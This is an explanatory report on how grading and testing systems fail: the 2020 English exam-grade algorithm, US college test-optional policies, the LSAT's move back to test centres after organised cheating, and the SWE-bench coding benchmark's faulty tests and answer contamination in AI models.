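The model measured class size by the harmonic mean of that year's entry, n, and the total entry in the earlier years, m, which is 2nm/(n + m). This average is low if either number is low. Pupils got their teachers' grades if it was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the model mixed the two. For example, a class of 6 with 18 pupils in the earlier years has a harmonic mean of 9, so the teacher's grades counted for 60% of the predicted distribution and the statistics for 40%. A school entering pupils for a subject for the first time had no past results,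 so even a class of 30 kept its teacher's grades.

The generous grades in small classes pushed up the national results. Ofqual could have offset this by lowering everyone else's grades, but it chose not to penalise pupils in large classes. Pupils in small classes still had a considerable advantage. In German, 70% of schools had a small enough entry to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of candidates with an A or better exceeded the national prediction by 15.8 percentage points in German and by 0.4 in mathematics.

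Fee-paying schools seem to have benefited most, probably because they teach many small classes. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes are often large. Ofqual thought the differences between types of school were similar to those in a normal year, but none of the changes the year before had reached two points.

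### The model lasted four days

Before the 2020 results, Ofqual told a parliamentary committee that it expected A-level grades to rise by about 2% on average (Ofqual, 2020). The forecast was good, as 27.6% of the A-level grades issued in England on 13 August were A or A*, up 2.4 percentage points from 2019. The teachers' grades would have put the figure at 37.7%.

To achieve this, the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. After days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Each pupil then received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Universities had already spent four days filling places using the model's grades.

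Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the model predicted the grades of more than 90% of students to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual compared this with the normal inconsistency between examiners. But the test assumed that the ranking within each school was correct, and an applicant can miss out on a university place by a single grade. Ofqual also found no evidence that the model was biased against any ethnic or social group.

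That finding can be true while the model is badly wrong about individuals. Suppose two schools have pupils with similar GCSE results, but one has a record of poor A-level teaching and hired an excellent teacher in 2019. The model would give that school's pupils too few good grades, and errors in the other direction at other schools could cancel this out in the national figures. An exam is also an imperfect sample of what a candidate can do, but the sample comes from that candidate. In a large class, the only information the model used about a pupil's own work in the subject was the pupil's place in the teacher's ranking.

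People had warned of this beforehand. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of emails released under freedom of information law, includes a warning that relying on schools' past results risked having inequality "baked into the system" and would count against improving schools. Ofqual published a film and a factsheet about the model, but told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that the precise details would come only on results days. Schools therefore could not run the model on their own pupils and point out strange results before the pupils saw them.

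### Three years to restore the old standard

The government cancelled exams again in 2021. This time teachers decided the grades based on pupils' work, and no model adjusted them. JCQ's annual results for England show how far top grades rose and how they fell once exams returned.

| Year | A-level grades at A or A* in England | How pupils got their grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25.2% | Exams |
| 2020 | 38.1% | The higher of the teacher's grade and the model's |
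| 2021 | 44.3% | Teachers' grades |
| 2022 | 35.9% | Exams, with results set about midway between 2019 and 2021 |
| 2023 | 26.5% | Exams, with results set close to the 2019 standard |

Exam boards did this by moving the grade boundaries. In 2022 they set the boundaries lower than they would have before the pandemic. In 2023 Ofqual had the boards return almost to the pre-pandemic standard, with a small allowance for disrupted schooling.

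If the pupils of these years were about equally able, someone who was better than 70% of candidates in a subject would have got a B in 2019, an A in the next three years, and a B again in 2023. Employers who compare those grades without looking at the date will rank some applicants wrongly. Returning to 2019 standards in 2022 would have limited this problem to two years, but it would have cut the share of top grades by more than two-fifths in a single summer, when some people with the generous grades of 2021 were applying for the same university places after a year out.

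Leaving the grades high would have been worse for selection, because a university choosing among strong applicants learns less from an A when 44% of grades are A or A*. Ofqual could restore the standard because it regulated every board that awarded the grades and could assume that each year's eighteen-year-olds were about as able as the previous year's.

### Most American colleges make scores optional

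Nobody had comparable authority over American admissions, where each college set its own policy on the SAT and its rival, the ACT. Some had stopped requiring scores long before the pandemic, starting with Bowdoin College in Maine in 1969. In 2019, 55% of colleges still required them, but only 4% did for students starting in autumn 2022, according to Smithsonian magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT* (2026).

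A college that makes test scores optional puts more weight on other evidence, such as school grades. Teachers at different high schools mark to different standards, and nobody adjusts their grades to make them comparable, as a testing body does with scores from two versions of a test. Many grades have also risen so far that strong applicants bunch at the maximum of 4.0. Among students who started at Dartmouth College after applying in 2017 and 2018, the average school grade was already 3.86.

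### MIT brings the tests back in 2022

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was among the first prominent universities to require test scores again. In a March 2022 MIT News *Q&A*, MIT's dean of admissions, Stuart Schmill, said that in most cases the university could not reliably predict that applicants would do well without considering test scores alongside their grades and coursework. The mathematics score mattered most. The result held after MIT's researchers controlled for socioeconomic background.

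While other universities waited to see how students admitted without scores did, MIT looked back over 20 years of its own records, to a time when it admitted students with a wider range of mathematics scores. Selingo, a journalist who covers higher education, reports that too many of the students with lower scores had failed to graduate.

This was a sensible way to study the question, because a university that admits only people with near-perfect scores can't learn how anyone else would do there. But the Q&A gives no sample size or effect size, so an outsider can't judge how strong the relationship was. MIT is also a special case. Every student there has to take, or test out of, two semesters of calculus and two of calculus-based physics, so a mathematics test is likely to predict how well they do.

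Schmill also argued that tests help poorer applicants, because a student can prepare for the SAT with free materials but usually can't make a high school offer advanced calculus, and overworked teachers may not write long letters of recommendation. He added that MIT did not prefer perfect scores, and that it gave scores no further weight once they and the rest of the application showed that a student was ready for the coursework.

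### Dartmouth and the scores that applicants withheld

Dartmouth published much more of its evidence. In *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) studied applicants from before and after Dartmouth made scores optional. Among about 4,000 who enrolled, SAT scores alone accounted for 22% of the variation in first-year college grades, school grades alone for 9%, and the two together for 25%. An extra 100 SAT points went with a college grade average about 0.16 points higher on a 4.0 scale.

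The predictor left 78% of the variation unexplained, so it is far from a complete measure of academic ability. It was still the best predictor Dartmouth had, and adding school grades improved the prediction only slightly.

Under Dartmouth's test-optional policy, 46% of applicants did not have a score considered. Dartmouth had received scores for about a fifth of them, roughly 5,000 people, who then asked it to ignore those scores. The admissions office did so, but the researchers could later look up the scores and compare these applicants with others who had similar scores and used them.

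They did this separately for "less-advantaged" applicants, meaning those from a poorer neighbourhood or a struggling high school, or whose parents had not been to college. Among those who scored from 1450 to 1490, Dartmouth admitted 7.4% of those who submitted their scores and 2.0% of those who withheld them. Submitting a score in the same range made little difference for more-advantaged applicants.

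Dartmouth's admissions office compares each score with the others from the applicant's school and neighbourhood. Applicants could find out that about three-quarters of Dartmouth students had scored above 1440, and many with a 1400 concluded that their score would count against them. They had no way of knowing that, in the years when everyone had to submit a score, a less-advantaged applicant with a 1400 was about twice as likely to get in as a better-off applicant with the same score.

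Three of the same researchers followed up with *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025), which covers about 99,000 applicants. They estimate that less-advantaged applicants who scored 1420 or more had a 10.2% chance of admission if they reported the score and 2.9% if they did not. For applicants who would be the first in their family to go to college, the chances were 10.0% and 4.3%.

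Applicants chose whether to reveal their scores, so those who hid a 1450 may also have had weaker essays or recommendations, which would make withholding the score look more harmful than it was. The estimates also assume that the hidden scores the researchers could see were typical of those they couldn't. But it's hard to see why weaker essays would explain a large gap among poorer applicants and almost none among richer ones, so withholding scores probably accounts for much of the gap.

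Cascio and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year scored above 1400 and withheld the score. If revealing it had raised each applicant's chance of admission by 5.4 percentage points, as in the comparison above, Dartmouth would have made about 54 more offers a year to such students. The college takes about 1,200 students a year, so other applicants would have lost those places, some of them also poor. Sacerdote and colleagues say that lower-scoring disadvantaged students appear to have gained from the optional policy, because Dartmouth admitted them more often when it could not see their scores.

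In February 2024 Dartmouth announced that it would require test scores again. Dartmouth (2024) said a main reason was that tests help it find promising students from poorer backgrounds whom it might otherwise miss.

### The study of students at several elite colleges

Dartmouth's researchers also worked with Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, on a study that other colleges later cited. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,620 students at several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). The students started between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020.

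The researchers compared students at the same college and in the same year, and adjusted for family income, race, sex and other characteristics. Students with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades averaging 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. Students with school grades of 4.0 averaged less than 0.1 points higher in their first year than those with 3.2, a gap about as large among applicants as the one between the two SAT scores. Students admitted without scores did about as well as those with 1300.

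The figures for failure are less clear. In the paper's introduction, students who scored 1200 are 42 percentage points more likely than those who scored 1600 to get at least one grade of C+ or lower, but the regression in its results table implies a gap of about 26 points. Either gap would be large, since only about a quarter of all the students got such a grade.

Friedman and colleagues also found no evidence that the SAT underrates disadvantaged students. If expensive coaching inflated rich students' scores, poor students with the same scores should get better grades at college. But among students who scored 1400, those from disadvantaged high schools got almost the same college grades as those from other schools, and students whose parents had not been to college got slightly lower grades than students whose parents had.

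This is good evidence against one kind of bias. It can't rule out a disadvantage that affects both the test and the first year of college, such as having to work long hours. It also doesn't mean that rich and poor children are equally likely to get a high score. Children from the richest fifth of American families are seven times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to get at least 1300 on the SAT or the equivalent on the ACT, according to Smithsonian magazine.

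Comparisons among students from the same high school support the idea that school grades predict badly partly because schools mark differently. In these comparisons, an extra point of school grades predicted 0.15 points at college instead of 0.10, while the SAT's predictive power fell slightly but remained greater than that of grades. An admissions office that knows a school well can therefore learn more from its grades than one that has never seen an applicant from there, which fits what happened to applicants who withheld their scores at Dartmouth.

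### California drops the tests anyway

The University of California (UC) had similar evidence and made the opposite decision. In 2020 its faculty task force concluded that test scores predicted first-year grades better than school grades did, as Cascio and colleagues note. That May the university's governing board voted to phase out the SAT and ACT because it wanted to lower barriers to entry and the pandemic had made the tests hard to take. UC now ignores the scores even if applicants have them. MIT cited the UC study among its reasons for reinstating its own test requirement in 2022 (UCLA Faculty Association, 2022).

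UC's decision had a rational basis, since a test can predict grades well and still keep out people whom a public university wants to educate. Gigafact (2024), a fact-checking network, cites work by the economist Zachary Bleemer on an earlier UC programme that brought in more disadvantaged students by admitting those with high grades at school despite low SAT scores. Since 1998, Texas has similarly given places at most of its public universities to pupils in the top tenth of their high school class. Such a rule uses only the order of pupils within each school, so it avoids comparing grades between schools. Ofqual's model also relied on that order, but the Texas rule is public and pupils know about it before they do the work.

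The evidence is mixed on whether test-optional policies increase diversity. Dartmouth received 35% more applications after it stopped requiring scores, but the spread of incomes in applicants' neighbourhoods was much the same, and the largest change was a rise in the share of international applicants from 17% to 24%. Gigafact also cites a study of about 100 private universities in which test-optional policies made enrolment more diverse. Both results can be right, because the study measured who enrolled rather than who applied and included many colleges less selective than Dartmouth.

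School grades also have a larger role in studies of less selective groups. Research on pupils in Chicago's public schools found that grades predicted who would finish college more strongly and consistently than ACT scores did. Elaine Allensworth, who co-wrote the study, explained the difference in The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024). Her study covered a general population of high school pupils before any college had selected them, whereas the Ivy-Plus students had already been through highly selective admissions. Hardly anyone gets into those colleges with poor grades, so grades vary too little among their students to explain much. Friedman and colleagues suggest another reason, that school grades partly reflect whether a pupil turns up to class. Attendance probably matters more for finishing a degree than for a first-year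 average at Harvard.

A study published in March 2026 looked at nearly 200 selective private colleges that had made scores optional before the pandemic, and found no effect on how many students stayed past the first year or graduated within six years. This is consistent with the Ivy-Plus results, because students admitted without scores can get lower grades than their classmates and still graduate, especially at colleges where most people do. A college that cares mainly about graduation therefore has less reason to bring the tests back than one that cares about first-year mathematics.

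UC's professors increasingly belong to the second group. In May 2026 more than 1,500 of them signed an open letter asking for tests to return for applicants in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, because they were having to reteach middle-school mathematics, which American pupils study at about eleven to fourteen. More than 600 professors from other fields later signed a letter supporting the return of tests for reading and writing. Their complaints are worth taking seriously, but testing ended at about the same time as schools closed for long periods, and we can't tell from the letters which did more harm.

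### Which colleges require scores now

Eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced a return to required testing by March 2025. Friedman and colleagues list Brown, Dartmouth, Harvard, Stanford, Yale and the California Institute of Technology among those that cited their study. Harvard reversed its policy in 2024. Raj Chetty, the director of Opportunity Insights, told the Harvard Gazette that recommendations, essays and extracurricular activities were even more prone to favour the rich than tests were (*A century of the SAT*, 2026). Princeton announced in October 2025 that it would require tests again, starting with applicants in 2027–28.

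The change has also reached public universities, including Purdue and the University of Florida. College Board, which earns much of its income from the SAT, points to others in Georgia and Tennessee. It says that adding SAT scores to school grades improves the prediction of first-year college grades by 22%, and by 38% for science and technology students. Chatbots may strengthen its case, because school grades depend partly on homework, which pupils can now do with a chatbot's help.

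Most colleges have not followed. FairTest counted about 2,300 colleges offering bachelor's degrees to students who started in autumn 2026. About 2,000 made scores optional and 80 refused to consider them, leaving roughly 220, or just under 10%, that required them. The number requiring scores is probably similar for the 2026–27 application cycle. FairTest's director, Harry Feder, thinks policies have reached "a kind of equilibrium" and that a few more elite colleges will probably bring back the requirement.

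Colleges have their own reasons to keep scores optional. One admissions dean told Selingo that an optional policy "gives you more degrees of freedom in selection". The policy can also make a college look more selective. At Dartmouth, the average score among applicants who reported one rose from 1421 to 1465 under the optional policy, although their school grades hardly changed. Many American colleges are also short of students because enrolment fell by 15% between 2010 and 2021, and colleges that admit nearly all their applicants have little use for a better way to choose among them.

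## The law school test taken at home, 2020–2026

Most applicants to American law schools take the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which measures reading and reasoning and is scored from 120 to 180. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, had replaced the paper version with a digital one in September 2019, so it could move quickly when the pandemic closed exam rooms. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, candidates in the United States first took the test at home in May 2020, and those abroad followed in October.

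LSAC gave 169,599 tests in the year to June 2021, 36% more than the year before, according to LSAC's *Test Registrants and Test Takers* (2026). In August 2026 it ended home testing for nearly everyone.

### What a remote proctor can't control

In remote proctoring, someone supervises the candidate over the internet. The candidate typically installs software that blocks other programs, then shows an identity document to the webcam and turns the camera around the room. A proctor watches the video during the test. Some systems also record the session and use software to flag unusual behaviour for a person to check.

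Staff at a test centre control the room as well as watch it. WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026) describes cubicles with the centre's own workstations, lockers for forbidden items, and staff who can deal with a technical fault. At home, the candidate chooses the room and uses their own computer and internet connection, and the proctor sees only what the camera shows. If the picture freezes, the proctor can't easily tell a bad connection from a deliberate interruption, and can't walk over to check.

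### A choice of home or test centre

From August 2023, candidates could choose between taking the test at home and at a test centre. LSAC had just replaced its proctoring company, ProctorU, with Prometric, which could supervise both kinds of test, and the first sitting went badly. Tipping the Scales' *Proctoring Issues Plague Thousands of LSAT Test Takers* reported that some candidates at home waited hours for a proctor. About 5,000 of the 19,463 people registered had problems, according to Above the Law's *LSAC Could Do Something Really Funny Next Month With LSAT Administration* (2023). More people then asked to take the September test in person, and LSAC gave them two extra weeks to switch.

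These failures were unrelated to cheating, but they weakened the argument that testing at home was more convenient. By January 2026 about 60% of candidates were using test centres.

### Organised cheating and mainland China

In August 2025 LSAC announced that it would suspend online testing in mainland China after the October test. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, LSAC executive vice president Susan Krinsky blamed companies and individuals there who were promoting cheating more and more aggressively. She added that they claimed to offer cheating services for almost every standardised test. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, said that some charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect LSAT score, and that these services collected and resold exam questions.

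LSAC had no test centres in mainland China, so suspending online testing left candidates with no way to take the LSAT there. By contrast, the GRE candidates whom ETS returned to paper in 2002 could still take their test on two dates. About 500 people took the LSAT in mainland China in 2024–25, according to ABA Journal's *Based on allegations of cheating services, online LSAT testing will be suspended*. If each took it once, they accounted for about 0.3% of that year's 173,094 tests. The suspension could therefore do little about cheating elsewhere, and an LSAC spokesman acknowledged that the same thing could happen in other countries.

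LSAC also tried changing the test. In January 2026 some candidates found no comparative passages, the paired texts that had been in the reading section for nearly 20 years. ABA Journal's *After cheating scandal, LSAT moves to in-center testing this summer* (2026) described this unannounced change as a measure against cheating.

### What the score holds show

On 11 February 2026 LSAC announced that almost everyone would have to use a test centre from August. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* gave one statistic in support: candidates at home made up only about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the "score holds".

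*Remote LSAT Ending Due to Cheating Concerns* (Tipping the Scales, 2026) explains that a hold delays a score while LSAC investigates a security or technical anomaly. If the 40% of candidates who test at home account for more than half of the holds, they are more than 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as candidates in a centre. If they account for 75% of the holds, they are 4.5 times as likely. LSAC didn't say how large the majority was, or how many holds there were.

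The figure doesn't measure the rate of cheating either, as an invented example with 10,000 candidates shows. Suppose that 1% of candidates cheat in each setting and LSAC's checks catch half of them, but technical faults and false alarms are more common at home.

| | At home | In a test centre |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Candidates who cheat | 40 | 60 |
| Holds on candidates who cheated | 20 | 30 |
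| Holds on honest candidates | 40 | 10 |
| All holds | 60 | 40 |

In this table, home candidates account for 60% of the holds even though they are no more likely to cheat than other candidates. But the number of holds would be the same if 3% of home candidates cheated and the checks caught only one in six. The real gap in cheating could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in holds. LSAC would have to publish the reasons for the holds and its investigation findings to allow a better estimate, and its public *Data Library* has no dataset on either.

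The statistic is better evidence for LSAC's more modest claim that test centres would reduce delays for candidates. If everyone in the example had the centre's rate of holds, the total would fall from 100 to about 67. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because some people who would have cheated at home will try it in a centre.

LSAC could justify the move to test centres without knowing the exact rate of cheating, because it had evidence of an organised trade in cheating, and proctors have fewer ways to stop it when candidates test at home. Centres also offered honest candidates a more reliable test.

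### Who can still take the test at home

Home testing lets people sit the LSAT without a long journey or a day away from work or children, and it suits some disabled candidates better. Krinsky called it a "vital service" during the pandemic and accepted that some people would still prefer it, but concluded that security mattered more.

LSAC answered the argument about distance by reporting that 93% of the domestic candidates who took the November 2025 test lived within an hour of a test centre, and 99.7% within three hours (*LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon*, 2026). This sample includes people who chose to test at home, so it is a fairer measure than a count of those who already used centres. There were 35,465 test takers that month, so roughly 2,500 lived more than an hour away and about 100 more than three hours away.

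Candidates can ask to test at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre with free places. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, says they must document the distance and accept stricter security, including a live human proctor. In its July account, LSAC measures the three hours by car and limits the exception to domestic tests. A candidate who doesn't drive could therefore have a much longer journey and still not qualify.

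LSAC also allows home testing for some medical and disability-related reasons, such as needing a human reader whose voice would disturb others in a test centre. The rule covers only the multiple-choice test, not the separate writing sample that candidates must submit.

The figures cover distance well but leave out people who can't easily get a day off or find childcare. But home testing has its own barriers, because it requires a quiet room, a suitable computer and a reliable internet connection, all of which a test centre provides.

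The exceptions leave a security risk. Graeme Blake, an LSAT tutor, argued in Spivey Consulting's *August 2026 LSAT Changes with Ellen Cassidy and Graeme Blake* (2026) that the new rule would reduce cheating by individuals but not the theft of questions. One exempt candidate can still copy questions for thousands of others to study.

Cassidy, also a tutor, replied that a smaller group would be easier to investigate. About 10,400 people took the August 2025 test at home. In a sitting of that size, about 80 people would qualify for the distance exception, and some others would have medical exceptions. LSAC would know much more about each of them. That would make a thief easier to trace, but only after the questions had leaked. The services that Reuters investigated had also obtained questions from in-person tests at centres.

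### ACCA and the GRE

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international accountancy body, also moved exams to students' homes during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating was becoming too sophisticated for its safeguards. ETS, by contrast, launched a home version of the GRE in 2020 and kept offering it after its test centres reopened.

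Whether to end home testing depends on candidates' access to test centres as well as on cheating. LSAC could end it fairly easily because most of its candidates already used centres and nearly all the domestic ones lived near one. A body whose candidates are more spread out would have to exclude more of them or pay for more centres.

### The first tests back in centres

LSAC aimed to have more than 32,000 places in test centres for August 2026. That was roughly double the number used a year earlier, when about 16,200 of the 26,559 people who took the August test did so in a centre. Registrations had risen by about 5%, to about 28,000, or about 7,000 people a day over four days. That is half the daily average ETS would have faced under the GRE redesign it cancelled in 2007 for lack of places.

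LSAC's target number of places was enough in theory, but popular times still ran out. LSAC's *LSAT Inbox* includes a question from a candidate who found all the "prime slots" taken when scheduling opened. LSAC has not published how many places it actually had or how far people travelled.

Gladney (2026), in *More Than Medians*, reported in August that registrations for the September test were more than 40% above the previous year's, so demand had not collapsed. Gladney, who runs admissions at the University at Buffalo's law school, thought the end of home testing might have affected when people planned to take the test. There was little sign of a rush to take the last home tests, since the combined number of test takers in April and June rose only about 5%.

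The main complaint about the August test was that some candidates saw a reading section without the usual dividers between passages. They lost track of where they were and had to guess at the last questions. Test Ninjas' *Exam Feedback* (2026), a test-preparation company's summary of Reddit posts, reports that LSAC extended the deadline for complaints and offered retakes. PowerScore's *August 2026 LSAT Recap* (2026) also discusses formatting errors and problems with proctors. The missing dividers were probably a fault in the new testing software, which LSAC had introduced at the same time as the centre requirement.

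Candidates mostly liked the centres, though some waited an hour or more past their scheduled time. People who post about an exam on Reddit aren't a representative sample, but the change since August 2023 is still encouraging. Blake had said before the August test that many of his students had to retake the LSAT because of problems with remote proctors, and very few because of problems in a centre.

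LSAC has published no count of score holds since August, so outsiders can't check whether they have fallen as it predicted.

### Have scores fallen?

If many people got high scores by cheating at home, top scores should become rarer. The best public figures so far come from LSAC's *YTD US Applicants from Region/State of Permanent Residence* (2026), which gives the highest score of each person who had applied to an American law school by mid-October.

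| Mid-October | Applicants with a score | Highest score 170 or above | Highest score 175 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,839 | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 8,217 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 10,295 | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| 2025 | 13,425 | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| 2026 | 14,632 | 17.7% | 5.2% |

Top scores had not become rarer by then or two weeks later. In LSAC's *Year To Date American Bar Association 2027 Applicant and Application Counts* (2026), the number of applicants with 175 or above was up 12.3% from a year earlier, compared with 5.3% for applicants with any score.

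This is weak evidence that home testing did no harm, because many of these applicants had taken the test at home before August. LSAC's *Interpreting Recent LSAT Score Trends* (2026) warns that applicants' scores can come from several testing years and that people often cancel low ones. Even a complete set of new results might not settle the question. If one in 100 home candidates had cheated to reach 175 or above, and 40% of candidates tested at home, ending the cheating would lower the share of such scores by about 0.4 percentage points. The share among applicants rose by about that much between 2024 and 2025, with no change in where people could take the test.

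The long rise in scores also has plausible causes other than home testing. LSAC says high scores had been becoming more common for about seven years, starting before the pandemic. It points to free practice materials and an increase from four test dates a year to eight, which makes it easier to retake the test. Scores fell in 2021–22, when candidates were taking the test at home. Cassidy dates the surge to the move home in 2020, but blames it mostly on the first home test, which had three sections instead of five and, in her view, generous scoring.

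A better check is whether scores still predict how students do at law school. LSAC says the LSAT remained the best predictor of first-year grades in studies covering tests taken from about 2016 to 2024, including several years of home testing. That makes very widespread cheating unlikely, though a small number of false scores would barely affect the result. Most of the first students admitted with scores from the 2026 centre tests will start in autumn 2027. On LSAC's usual timetable, a study including their first-year grades would appear in early 2029.

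## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark repaired, replaced and abandoned

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix faults in real software. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published it in October 2023. OpenAI released a repaired version in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026.

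Some models tested on SWE-bench had been exposed to the answers, as some GRE test takers had. The benchmark's automatic marking also often rejected correct work, a problem that hardly arose in the exam cases.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

Programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, report a fault by opening an "issue". Someone then proposes a fix in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept merged ones that fixed an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and check the result.

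They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue and all the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and writes a change to the code. A program applies the change and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with others (a median of 51) that passed both before and after. The model fails the task if any of these tests fails.

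Using tests makes marking cheap and consistent across models. But the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well.

The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing scores on older issues with scores on issues from 2023. When they gave Claude 2 the files that needed changing, it solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones. Scores this low could hardly have revealed much contamination. The researchers pointed out that they could keep adding new issues that no existing model would have seen in training, but the version that became the industry standard was a fixed set.

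### The repair of August 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how much its models could do on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. A benchmark that underrated the models could therefore hide a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task about a software library that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

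OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. In total, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI picked 500 of the rest and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

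GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Removing difficult tasks would also have raised the score, but scores rose even among tasks that the reviewers had rated as equally difficult. This suggests that the removed tasks were mostly impossible, not just difficult. OpenAI published all the reviewers' labels so others could check them.

The review paid less attention to faults that make scores too high. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 solutions that had passed the original benchmark's tests. In some cases, the issue or its comments contained the fix, and in others, weak tests accepted a wrong one. Leaked fixes accounted for 32.67% of the successful solutions, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks.

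### A test that demands an unmentioned name

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

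In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of software. A user complained that this program ignored type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

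Suppose a model writes a function called `read_type_hint` that produces exactly this diagram. The hidden test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer happened to choose. That name doesn't appear in the issue. Python can't find it, so it stops with an error before running any test in the file, and the model fails. A model that has memorised the original fix can use the right name and pass. Among models able to do the job, the item therefore favours those trained on the answer.

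In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 usually passed, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions. Even 16.4% is more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

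### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which its description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, a widely used tool for building websites, might have added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details. For some tasks, every model tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a few-character change to Django's rule for valid usernames, with the correct line numbers.

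A questioner who knows the answer may give it away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks each model could recall. A model that recited a fix might also have solved the task without remembering it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the code in Verified by renaming its parts, reordering them and rewriting some passages, without changing what the software did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. A fourth model lost 14.4 percentage points, but that was on 300 tasks chosen because models showed the strongest signs of remembering them.

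Most of the drop came from the new names. Models also took more steps to find the right place in the code. On one Django task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

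Familiarity with a project can also be a legitimate skill. A programmer who has used Django for years will find the right file faster. The disguise removes this advantage along with some of the benefit of having memorized the answers, but a model that recalls the logic of a fix may still apply it under new names. The fall in scores is therefore only a rough guide to how much contamination had raised them.

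### Three explanations for a score of 80%

A score of 80% on Verified can reflect real ability, memorised answers, or a ceiling created by faulty tests. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, as the audit found, and that a model can pass those only if it has memorised the answers. If a model could solve a share p of the fair tasks unaided, and has memorised a share m of all tasks, its score is

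0.836 × (m + (1 − m)p) + 0.164m

These three invented models would all get about the same score.

| | Fair tasks it could solve unaided | Tasks it has memorised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 0% | 80% |
| Model B | 85% | 31% | 80% |
| Model C | 70% | 52% | 80% |

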